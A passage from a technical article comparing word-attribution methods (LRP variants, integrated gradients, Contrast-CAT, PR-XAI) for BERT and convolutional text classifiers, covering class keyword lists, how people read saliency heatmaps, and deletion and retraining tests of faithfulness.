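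For someone with a BERT classifier, the most useful result may be that gradient × input performed poorly. It found the subject less than half as often as gradient saliency did, even though gradient × input, unlike gradient saliency, gives signed scores. On GPT-2 small it did no better than chance. The argument for using gradient × input in shallow networks, where it equals LRP with the basic rule, doesn't apply to transformers.

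The task is limited evidence about classifiers. It assumes that a model which picks the right verb form does so because of the subject, and the model chooses between two verb forms rather than between topics. CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit also all did worse than random scores when they had to give positive scores to the subject and zero or negative scores to everything else. A positive score on such a task therefore doesn't identify the subject, even when the highest score usually does.

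### Comparison with leaving words out

The last row of the toy example's table is a leave-one-out score, the change in the logit when one word is removed. It doesn't depend on any propagation rule, but it is slower to compute than LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well LRP approximates it. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on the short sentences of SST and the longer reviews of IMDB, then masked one token at a time. For each text, they calculated the correlation between the tokens' leave-one-out scores and their LRP attributions.

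They also ran deletion tests. The deletion gap in the next table is the model's average output when they delete the lowest-scoring tokens first, minus its average output when they delete the highest-scoring tokens first, so a larger gap is better. Attention rollout, one of the baselines, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores everything else in the network.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
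|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. On IMDB the two were almost equal. You et al. suggest that words in longer reviews are more strongly correlated. If a review calls a film dull four times, deleting one instance barely changes the prediction, so leave-one-out gives all four a low score.

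That would also help explain why leave-one-out did much worse than both versions of LRP in the deletion test on IMDB. The test removes many words together, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single word. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows that the scores don't predict the effect of removing one word, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, especially for long texts.

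You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement on SST to two sources of error in the attention softmax. When all match scores are equal, the softmax still produces equal non-zero weights, and the rule spreads relevance over tokens that may have contributed nothing. When match scores are large but similar, the slope at that point is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. To locate the problem, they switched from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's in one layer at a time. The largest gains came from middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST. In earlier layers, sending relevance through the attention weights could work better.

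Their other criticism is that, for products in general, AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies the inputs. The function x1 · x2 · x3 equals 24 at (2, 3, 4) in any order. But if the program multiplies x1 and x2 first, AttnLRP's equal split gives 12 to x3 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The scores differ even though the function is the same and deleting any of the three inputs would reduce the output to zero.

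To test whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two attention networks without a softmax, which computed the same function but did the multiplications in different orders, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistent scores are not necessarily accurate. In ordinary transformers, the attention softmax comes between the two products, so the order of multiplication is fixed. The experiment therefore shows that the equal split is arbitrary more than it shows a practical problem with BERT.

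No version of LRP has been shown to be best for every classifier. On short texts, CP-LRP is the better substitute for leave-one-out and is simpler to implement, and its scores add up to the logit except for the shares assigned to biases. AttnLRP can detect words that affect the prediction by redirecting attention. For single sentences, though, leave-one-out often takes little enough compute to run directly, so there is little reason to approximate it.

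### Should positions get relevance?

A BERT token's first vector is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, so its relevance belongs partly to the position. For example, one number in the sum might be 2, with 1.5 from the word vector and 0.5 from the position vector. If that number has a relevance of 4, the basic rule assigns 3 to the word and 1 to the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers don't separate out the position's share, and prove that ignoring it violates conservation.

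Llama and many other recent models instead encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Relevance can reach these rotations only through the attention softmax, so Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP. Their method collects the rotations' relevance separately in every layer, discards negative values, and adds the rest to the positive part of the word's relevance. The final scores therefore contain no evidence against the class.

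Bakish and colleagues tested this on Llama models fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews, by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance. For Llama 2 7B, their main error measure fell from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52 in the first test, and from 6.55 to 6.33 in the second. For the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA, they report a 51.41% improvement in the first test, but in their table that figure is for the scores from position alone, which reduced the error from 8.07 to 3.92. The combined scores reduced it by 39%, and were slightly worse than AttnLRP in the second test.

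Position scores alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP's word scores on Llama 2 7B, even though the task depends on vocabulary. This is probably because each position holds one token and its score comes from the relevance of the query and key there. The position scores would then partly measure how much the prediction depends on attention to the token, as well as on its position.

Adding the two parts can be reasonable for a single prediction, but keeping them separate is safer for a class keyword list. Adding them could move a word that often opens a document up the list because of its position, and the reader would not be able to tell.

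### Methods built for transformer classifiers

Other methods combine gradients with the vectors or attention weights inside the network instead of following LRP's rules. AttCAT, from 2022, multiplies a token's vector in each layer by the gradient at that layer, weights the result by the attention the token receives, and adds up the results across layers. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, argue that much of the information in these vectors is irrelevant to the class. For "It is very slow", which BERT classified as a negative review, AttCAT failed to highlight "slow".

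Contrast-CAT therefore subtracts a reference before multiplying:

score of token i = Σ_ℓ α_i^ℓ · Σ_dimensions (gradient at a_i^ℓ) × (a_i^ℓ − r_i^ℓ)

Here a_i^ℓ is the token's vector in layer ℓ, α_i^ℓ is its average attention there, and r_i^ℓ is the vector at the same position in a training text that scores below 0.001 for the target class. The method repeats this with 30 such texts to get 30 sets of scores. It then runs a deletion test on each set and averages the sets that do much better than the mean.

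Han, Lee and Lee compared Contrast-CAT with eleven other methods on BERT-base. Their main measure is the average drop in the class's probability as 10% to 90% of the tokens disappear, highest scores first. Contrast-CAT led on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Contrast-CAT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.703 | 0.560 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.687 | 0.494 |
| SST-2 | 0.654 | 0.463 |
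| IMDB | 0.738 | 0.644 |

These margins are large, but the method selects its scores with one deletion test and is then evaluated on another, so part of the advantage comes from the selection. Selecting among 30 sets of scores by deleting tokens one by one also takes up to 30 runs of the classifier per token, while leave-one-out takes one. The choice of reference matters too. With references from the target class itself, the result on Amazon fell to 0.144.

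The same paper includes the check recommended for LRP in convolutional networks, ranking the words again for a different class. Raw attention weights gave exactly the same ranking for both classes because the forward pass doesn't depend on which class the user wants to explain. Partial LRP had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 between the two classes' rankings, and an LRP version from 2017 had 0.53 to 0.73. Contrast-CAT and AttCAT stayed below 0.05. The comparison didn't include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so it doesn't show how well those separate the classes.

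Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, apply integrated gradients in every layer, not just to the input. Their method, CA-LIG, multiplies the resulting token scores by the gradients of the attention weights, then multiplies the layers' matrices together so the final scores account for the mixing between tokens. With 50 steps for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, it needs about 600 forward and backward passes per text.

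The signs of CA-LIG's scores are hard to interpret. If a token has a negative score and the gradient of the attention weight is also negative, their product is positive. Multiplying matrices across twelve layers can flip signs again. Because of the rescaling in each layer, the scores also don't add up to a change in the logit, unlike those of plain integrated gradients.

The evidence for CA-LIG on text mainly concerns plausibility. On film reviews, its top words overlapped more with the passages people had marked as decisive than the top words of five established methods did. The faithfulness tests, which add or remove parts of the input, used images. In one of Mersha and Kalita's examples from 20 Newsgroups, a post on Christianity, "god", "bible" and "christ" had high scores, while "thief" and "night" had negative ones. They approve of the negative scores because the two words are metaphorical.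 But "a thief in the night" comes from the New Testament, so positive scores would have looked just as sensible.

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) treats the transformer as a network, with a node for every token in every layer and links between neighbouring layers. In the best variant, the strength of a link is the attention weight times its gradient, averaged over the heads, with negative products set to zero. The method then runs PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. In PageRank, a node is important if important nodes link to it. The scores have no sign, like those of gradient saliency.

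On BERT-sized classifiers, PR-XAI had the largest average drop in probability on four of five datasets, while partial LRP was slightly ahead on Yelp. PR-XAI's lead was narrow, for example 0.412 against 0.405 for AttCAT on SST-2 and 0.402 against 0.396 for the next best method on AG News, a news topic dataset. Its advantage grew with length. In a separate test on IMDB with a newer encoder, it led AttCAT by 0.011 on the shortest quarter of the reviews and by 0.031 when the sample included all lengths. Azarkhalili and colleagues also added 100 to 200 tokens of neutral sentences to each side of the reviews. 71% of PR-XAI's top tokens fell within the original review, compared with 68% for AttCAT and 61% for raw attention.

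These figures don't show whether Contrast-CAT or PR-XAI is better, because the two papers use different classifiers and test details. As a result, AttCAT gets 0.644 on IMDB in one paper and 0.371 in the other. Neither paper includes AttnLRP. Contrast-CAT and PR-XAI both need a target class, access to the attention weights and more computation than a single backward pass.

### From token scores to word scores

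All these methods score tokens, but readers want scores for words. BERT's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and splits words outside it, mostly rare ones such as names, technical terms and misspellings, into several tokens. Ranking these words alongside common ones requires merging the scores of their tokens.

Suppose a post about medicine contains "kidney" as one token, "clinics" as two and "nephrologist" as four, with these scores:

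| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nephrologist | 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| clinics | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| kidney | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

"Nephrologist" ranks first by sum, last by mean and second by maximum, although the classifier and attribution method are the same in all three cases.

For methods whose scores divide up the logit, such as CP-LRP and integrated gradients, summing a word's token scores is the natural choice. The word scores then have the same total as the token scores, and each word gets the combined share of its tokens. The mean gives the average contribution of a word's tokens, which shrinks the scores of words rare enough to need several tokens. The maximum ignores all tokens but one and can even reverse the meaning of a signed score. For example, a word with token scores of −1.1 and 0.3 counts against the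 class by sum, but its maximum is positive.

When unsigned scores are summed, every part adds to the total, so a long word can reach the top through many small scores that are mostly noise. The maximum has a milder form of the same bias, because a word with four parts has four chances of a high score. *A Close Look* notes that squared gradient norms and sums of absolute slopes can both be added up over tokens. That makes the total for a word well defined, but it doesn't remove the advantage of long words. For gradient saliency, it is therefore worth checking whether the top words stay at the top when the mean is used instead.

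Whichever rule applies, merging should come before ranking and any deletion test. Removing only the highest-scoring part of "nephrologist" leaves fragments that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data, so the change in its output reflects the damaged word as well as the missing evidence.

Some scores go to special tokens rather than words. In the toy example, AttnLRP gave 0.21 to the classification token. Mersha and Kalita found that integrated gradients gave that token too much weight in a film review, and ALTI-Logit gave a high score to Llama's beginning-of-text token. Leaving these tokens out of a keyword list is sensible, but their total score should appear next to it. If they account for most of the logit, the listed words explain only a small part of the prediction.

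## Which words come out on top, and how should the list be read?

Sorting a document's words by score gives a ranking for that document, and combining the scores from many documents gives a ranking for a whole class. Arras and colleagues produced both rankings for 20 Newsgroups, using LRP on their convolutional network and their almost equally accurate linear model. They trained both models on 11,314 posts spread evenly over the twenty topics and tested them on 7,532 posts from a different period.

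### The top words for space and medicine

To make a list for a class, Arras and colleagues traced that class's logit in every test post, whatever the post was about. They then ranked the words by the highest score each one reached in any post. The network's top ten for two of the classes were:

| Rank | Space | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spacecraft (11.0) | symptoms (7.3) |
| 2 | orbit (10.8) | treatments (6.6) |
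| 3 | NASA (8.6) | medication (6.4) |
| 4 | Mars (7.8) | osteopathy (6.3) |
| 5 | moon (7.1) | ulcers (6.2) |
| 6 | orbiting (7.1) | sciatica (6.0) |
| 7 | Martian (6.8) | hypertension (6.0) |
| 8 | orbital (6.8) | herb (5.6) |
| 9 | shuttle (6.7) | doctor (5.4) |
| 10 | SMOS (6.6) | physician (5.1) |

Both lists have thirty words, and the rest are just as topical. The words "space" and "medicine" themselves rank fairly low, at 26th and 21st. The network treats uppercase and lowercase forms of a word as different words, so "NASA", "moon", "shuttle" and "space" each appear twice on the space list.

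Some of the top words, such as "SMOS" and "weightlessness", never occur in the training posts. The network can still score them because its word vectors were trained earlier on other text. The vector for "weightlessness" resembles those of words in the training posts about space, so the same filters respond to it. The linear model has no input feature for an unseen word and ignores it.

The linear model's lists include some words that have nothing to do with the topic. "She" is 20th for medicine because one medical test post uses it 18 times, and a linear score grows with the count. On the space list, the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" are 7th, 13th and 20th. "Pat" occurs in training posts on 16 topics, but 54.1% of its occurrences are in posts about space, as are 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry". "Nicho" occurs in only nine training posts, all about space.

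Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is better than the linear model at identifying relevant words, which is a judgement about plausibility. The names raise the linear model's logit for space, so LRP listed them correctly, and the problem is what the classifier learned. Part of the network's advantage may also come from its vocabulary. Every word without a pre-trained vector gets the same all-zero vector, so the network receives the same input for different unusual user names.

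The two classifiers also score the words within a single post differently. Arras and colleagues traced the medicine logit in a post about space and coloured each word by its score to make a heatmap. In the linear model's heatmap, "the", "is" and "of" had strong scores, while "sickness", "mental" and "distress" counted against medicine. Common words stay prominent partly because the model's adjustment for frequency raises the counts of rarer words but doesn't lower those of common ones. The network's heatmap was sparser because max-pooling leaves many words with a score of zero.

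### From document rankings to a class keyword list

A class keyword list combines the word rankings of many documents, which can hide large differences between methods. Arras and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the class lists from LRP and those from gradient saliency, but the two methods often disagreed within documents. When both traced the network's logit for the true topic of 1,165 posts on space, medicine and computer graphics, they agreed on the top word in 81.9% of the posts, the top two in 42.6% and the top four in 4.0%. A convincing class list is therefore weak evidence that a method ranks the words in each document correctly.

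The list also depends on how the scores are combined. In an invented example, one post about space is a long biography of an astronaut that uses "she" twenty times. Another post mentions lasagne, which the classifier happens to treat as strong evidence for space.

| Word | Scores for space | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 8 | 8 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| lasagne | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
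| orbit | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| the | 0.2 in each of 100 posts | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 |

The maximum puts "she" first because of a single unusual post. The sum puts "the" first, and the mean puts "lasagne" first. "Orbit" comes first only if we take the mean and drop words that occur in fewer than, say, three posts. The same cutoff wouldn't remove "she" from the top of the ranking by maximum, since it occurs in four posts.

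Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, describe the same dilemma. Sums let frequent words collect noise, and means favour words that occur only once. They work with anchors, which are words that usually preserve the classifier's prediction when other words in the document change. Their solution subtracts a penalty for the times when a word is not an anchor:

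score = (1/α) · (share of all anchor occurrences) − (1/α − 1) · (share of all other occurrences)

α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine rather than noise. With α = 0.5, suppose "the" makes up 3% of the anchors and 6% of the other occurrences. Its score in percentage points is 2 · 3 − 6 = 0. If "Christmas" makes up 1% of the anchors and 0.1% of the rest, it scores 2 · 1 − 0.1 = 1.9 and ranks higher despite being much rarer. Mor and colleagues applied this score to a classifier that detects spam among toy reviews, and "Christmas" was one of the top words. Deleting the words on their list lowered the spam probability more than deleting the words chosen by sum or mean.

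Combining a word's scores across documents can discard their signs. *TopEx* (2023) adds up the absolute values of a word's scores and optionally divides the sum by how often the word occurs. A word that strongly supports a class in half the documents and strongly opposes it in the other half then ranks near the top. The resulting list is useful for finding influential words, but it doesn't show which ones support the class.

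The list also depends on which documents are included. Arras and colleagues used every test post, so a post about sick astronauts could contribute words to the medicine list. Other researchers use only correctly classified texts, including Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, who studied eight kinds of web text, such as how-to pages and lyrics. They scored the words with integrated gradients, kept the top 20 in each text, averaged their scores, and dropped words that occurred in fewer than five texts. They also filtered out words that rarely reappeared when they retrained the classifier. Before filtering, the top ten words for informational descriptions included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears". Applying the same procedure to misclassified texts would show which words are associated with errors.

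Unlike a list made from training documents, a list made from test documents can contain words unseen in training, like "weightlessness", but it may miss a spurious word the classifier learned if that word doesn't occur in the test set.

In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) made keyword lists for a BERT classifier that assigns Swedish parliamentary speeches to one of two parties. They scored words with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of a text. They took the ten strongest words from each correctly classified speech, added up each word's scores, divided the sum by the word's total number of occurrences, and dropped words found in only one or two speeches. The Moderates' list began with the Swedish words for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency", and ended with those for "as"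 and "one".

Dividing a word's total effect by all its occurrences pushes common words down the list even when they matter. Suppose a common word adds 0.01 to the logit each time and occurs 300 times in the collection. Its total effect is 3, the same as a rare word that occurs three times and adds 1 each time, but its mean effect is a hundred times smaller. Saynova and colleagues think their classifier uses such small differences in common words. It was right about 80% of the time, while two people who tried the task on 100 speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time. A list for human readers may reasonably omit these words, but it then shows only part of what the classifier relies on.

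### Signs and sizes

With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so Saynova and colleagues could use the sign of a score to decide which party's list a word belonged on. The word for "the budget bill" appeared on both lists, probably because its effect depends on the context. With twenty classes, a negative score for the space class doesn't show which other class the word supports, if any, and finding out requires tracing the other logits.

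The linear model's negative scores for "sickness" and "distress" may also partly reflect each word's share of the bias.

A score near zero can mean that the classifier didn't use the word, that large positive and negative effects cancelled out, or that max-pooling assigned the whole score to another mention of the same thing. On a class list, effects can also cancel out across documents. If "stars" scores 2 in reviews that mention "five stars" and −2 in those that mention "no stars", its mean may be zero even though it affected the prediction for every review.

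The size of a score depends on the document as well as the word. If two posts both have a logit of 6 for space, a word scores 2 in a post where three words contribute equally, but only 0.02 in a post where 300 do. Scores also depend on the classifier's confidence. If every score in one post is ten times the matching score in another, the words have the same relative importance in both, but a mean over the two posts mostly reflects the first.

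Dividing each score by the logit turns the scores into shares, but this fails when positive and negative evidence nearly cancel. Scores of 5 and −4.9 add up to a logit of 0.1, so the shares would be 50 and −49. Arras and colleagues instead scale the colours in each heatmap by the largest absolute score in that document. The strongest word then always gets the deepest colour, even if its score is tiny, so readers shouldn't compare colours between heatmaps.

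Rönnqvist and colleagues scale each text's scores so that their squares add up to one. This prevents texts with large outputs from dominating the average, but it favours short texts. Each word scores 0.71 in a text of two equally important words, but only 0.10 in a text of a hundred. A word may therefore rank high because of a few very short texts, which is worth checking.

Comparing scores between classes can also mislead. "Spacecraft" scored 11.0 for space and "symptoms" scored 7.3 for medicine, but "spacecraft" isn't necessarily the better clue to its topic. The two scores come from different posts, and "spacecraft" may also raise the logits for other classes.

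### When words work together

Giving each word a single score can hide interactions between words. *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues, 2018) traced the predictions of a convolutional network that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. In a negative review, LRP highlighted both words of "no stars", while the signed gradient marked only "no". Highlighting the whole phrase is more helpful, but it doesn't show whether each word affects the prediction by itself or only in combination with the other.

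A small classifier might compute its logit for a negative review as ReLU(n + s − 1), where n is 1 if the review contains "no" and s is 1 if it contains "stars". The logit is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each word 0.5, while the basic LRP rule gives each word 1 and the bias −1. Deleting either word lowers the logit by 1, and so does deleting both. None of these word scores shows that each word has no effect without the other.

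Running the classifier on four versions of the text does reveal it:

interaction = F(both) − F(only "no") − F(only "stars") + F(neither) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

If the two words' effects simply added up, the result would be zero. A document with 400 words has 79,800 pairs, so this check makes sense only for a few pairs that look suspicious.

*IG2* (2024), which presents a variant of integrated gradients, reports a similar case in a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. "How" is ambiguous by itself and becomes a clue only in combination with other words, such as "do" in a question that asks for a description. A class list that separates "how" from "do" loses this information. Saynova and colleagues partly restore it by printing the 20 words before and after each occurrence of a keyword. This lets the reader see whether "stars" usually follows "five" or "no", though it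 doesn't measure the interaction.

### Word clouds for hidden units

A class list doesn't show which hidden units respond to topical words and which respond to names. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used LRP to describe each hidden unit separately, so that people could switch off the unhelpful ones. Their convolutional networks had only 30 filters, each spanning two, three or four words. The method works as follows:

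1. For each filter, collect the phrases that max-pooling selected in the training documents. These are the phrases that receive relevance if LRP starts from the filter's value instead of a class's logit.
2. Show them as a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activate the filter more strongly.
3. Ask ten crowdworkers which class the cloud fits, if any.
4. Disable the filter if the majority's answer differs from the class that the filter supports in the network.
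5. Retrain the final layer without the disabled filters.

A phrase's size in the cloud shows how strongly it activates the filter. Its effect on the class also depends on the filter's output weights, so the fourth step compares the two.

An initial experiment tested whether people could judge filters this way. The researchers trained networks on just 500 restaurant reviews and divided the filters into three groups of ten according to the workers' ratings. Disabling the best-rated group hurt performance more than disabling either of the others, and disabling the worst-rated group slightly improved it. On a product classification task with 100 training reviews, however, even the worst-rated filters were slightly useful.

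Another experiment trained convolutional networks with pre-trained word vectors on 863 posts from 20 Newsgroups to distinguish Christianity from atheism. Names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider were prominent in the word clouds for atheism, so these networks can rely on names, as the linear model did with "henry". Following the workers' votes, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled about 14 of the 30 filters on average. Macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. The names were presumably useful only where the same people kept posting.

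The method was less reliable at reducing gender bias. In networks that classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, disabling filters by majority vote cut the gap between genders from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. In networks that detected abusive language, the same procedure increased the bias. Many of their filters responded to phrases both abusive and about women, and the workers had left these filters on. When one annotator disabled every filter that involved gendered words, the bias mostly fell, but macro F1 dropped by 4% on the original dataset.

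A filter that responds to several patterns is hard to judge, since disabling it removes the useful patterns along with the harmful ones. Large models are also a problem, since BERT-base has 768 units before its final layer and would need a word cloud for each. Results for LSTMs were less promising than those for convolutional networks. The word clouds can also expose sensitive training text to the people who inspect them.

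### How people read highlighted text

Even if the scores are correct, readers can misjudge them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in a colour that showed its score. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The scores were random, so any systematic effect of a word's length or meaning had to come from the reader. A statistical analysis separated these effects from the effect of the colour.

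Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words cover a larger coloured area, but the effect declined after that. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose as the experiment went on. People also rated strongly positive or negative words as more important than neutral words with the same colour, apparently because they mixed in their own view of what should matter. One worker wrote that a full stop was unlikely to be important, even though its colour indicated that it was.

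A word's rating also depended on its rank within the sentence, so readers were partly comparing colours instead of judging each one separately. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice, but not the effect of rank. In a third study, the colours came from integrated gradients on a real sentiment classifier, and word length and rank again affected the ratings, so the distortions aren't limited to random scores.

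The third study also compared the colours with bar charts, which give every word the same drawing area. The bars eliminated the effect of word length but left most of the others, including rank. The researchers also tried correcting the colours in advance, based on the errors they had measured. This removed the effect of practice but introduced a different distortion for word length. Bars are a better default for comparing words of different lengths, such as "nephrologist" and "flu", but they don't stop readers from favouring the words they expect to matter.

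Neighbouring words also distort how people judge a word's importance. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 100 crowdworkers and sentences from Wikipedia. When the scores were random, a strongly coloured first word could make the second seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", but a strongly coloured neighbour made an unrelated word seem less important. With scores from a real attribution method, neighbours still affected the ratings, but in a different pattern. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat their results as proof that such effects exist, and they question whether explanations should keep showing a separate score for each word.

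## Do the highest-ranked words really drive the prediction?

Attribution methods can give the same word opposite rankings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares methods on BERT's prediction for a sentence from a film review. Gradient saliency and LIME gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on people's names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did so here.

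### Faithfulness and plausibility

Word scores are faithful if they reflect what drives the classifier's output, and plausible if people find them convincing. Both are matters of degree, and neither implies the other. When the linear newsgroup model gave "henry" a high score for space, the score was faithful but implausible. If a program highlighted every medical term in a post without running the classifier, its highlights would be plausible but unfaithful.

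Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) argue in *TextFocus* that faithfulness should come before plausibility. A faithful score can expose a fault in the classifier even when it looks implausible, whereas an unfaithful score can mislead people because it looks plausible. Asking people whether the highlighted words look right doesn't test faithfulness, because they don't know what the network computed.

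Nobody can get the correct importance scores for words directly from a large network, so every test of faithfulness needs a substitute for them. Some tests remove words and record how the output changes. Others use texts in which researchers planted the evidence themselves.

### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

Before their deletion test on the LSTM, Arras and colleagues had run a larger one on their convolutional networks, using the 4,963 test posts from 20 Newsgroups that had at least 100 words. They scored the words of each complete post once, then set up to 50 word vectors to zero in order of the scores and tracked the accuracy. The test had three variants:

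| Posts | Target class | Deleted first | Effect of a good ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True topic | Highest scores | Accuracy falls from 100% |
| Misclassified | True topic | Lowest scores | Accuracy rises from 0% |
| Misclassified | Wrongly predicted topic | Highest scores | Accuracy rises from 0% |

The researchers compared LRP with gradient saliency (the squared norm) and with the average of ten random deletion orders. Deleting words in the order given by LRP changed the accuracy most in all three variants. As on the LSTM, gradient saliency did worse than random deletion when the lowest-scoring words were deleted first.

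This happens because squared gradients have no sign. Suppose three words have LRP scores of 2, 0 and −2 for the true topic, and squared gradients of 5, 0 and 5. Deleting the word with the lowest LRP score helps, because that word counts against the topic. The word with the lowest squared gradient has no effect, so deleting it changes nothing. Random deletion sometimes removes a word that counts against the topic, so it can help more than deleting the word with the lowest squared gradient.

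The experiment is good evidence that signed contributions work better than unsigned sensitivity in this kind of network. It's weaker evidence for LRP in particular, because Arras and colleagues didn't test gradient × input, which is so close to LRP in these networks that it would probably have done nearly as well.

As words were deleted, networks whose filters spanned two or three words lost accuracy faster than the one whose filters covered single words. Arras and colleagues think that deleting a word also made its neighbours harder for the network to interpret. If so, part of the drop came from the effect on the remaining words.

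### Missing evidence or a strange text?

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with fifty words removed is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so the prediction may change because of the gaps themselves. This objection is weaker than usual for the newsgroup networks. Deleted words become all-zero vectors, which were already in the training data because every word without a pre-trained vector gets one. Even so, few real posts consist mostly of such words.

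This problem is more serious for transformers. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pre-training usually masks 12% or 15% of the tokens, while a deletion test can mask up to 100%, and that ordinary fine-tuning may make a model forget the mask token. They tested RoBERTa classifiers on completely masked texts, which reveal only their length. A classifier that handles masking properly should do at least as well on these as always guessing the most common class, but the classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

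Comparing the effect of deleting the top-ranked words with that of deleting random words helps, because both leave the text incomplete. But one deletion may disrupt the sentence more than the other. Deleting "not" and the main verb leaves a stranger sentence than deleting "the" and a comma, even if the classifier relied on none of them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and validity means training covered inputs changed in that way. An ordinary deletion test measures agreement but assumes validity.

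Repetition makes leave-one-out scores too low on long reviews, and it also distorts deletion tests. If "superb" and "loved" are each enough for a positive prediction, deleting "superb" alone changes the prediction little, so a faithful ranking looks poor.

### Retraining without the top words

One reply is to retrain the classifier on texts with the top words missing, so that the holes are no longer new to it. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images in 2019. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text and added a remedy for repetition:

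1. Train a classifier, score the words in every text, and mask the top 10%.
2. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
3. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask another 10% of the text, and repeat.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen words for comparison.

Rescoring in the third step should move "loved" to the top once "superb" is gone. The researchers checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information. They used a linear model's weights as scores. The version with rescoring matched the ideal removal order, and the version without it did worse.

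The summary score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of 100% would mean the first words masked contained everything useful, and a score of zero or less means the ranking was no better than a random one. The table gives the scores for two sentiment datasets, for SNLI (which asks whether one sentence follows from another) and for bAbI-2, a set of artificial reading puzzles.

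| Dataset | Classifier | Gradient saliency | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | LSTM | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST | RoBERTa | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | LSTM | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-2 | LSTM | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-2 | RoBERTa | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |

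Integrated gradients did best on sentiment with both classifiers and worst on the puzzles. On SNLI it had the highest score with RoBERTa but was worse than random with the LSTM. Performance usually fell most when the first 10% or 20% of the words were removed, which suggests that the lower part of a ranking is mostly noise.

Retraining has its own drawbacks. Each step evaluates a new classifier, so the result applies to an architecture on a task rather than to the trained model someone wants to explain. Masking can also reveal the label. If the test masks "bad" in negative reviews because the word supports the negative label, any remaining "bad" is probably in a positive review, and the new classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

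### Masking during training

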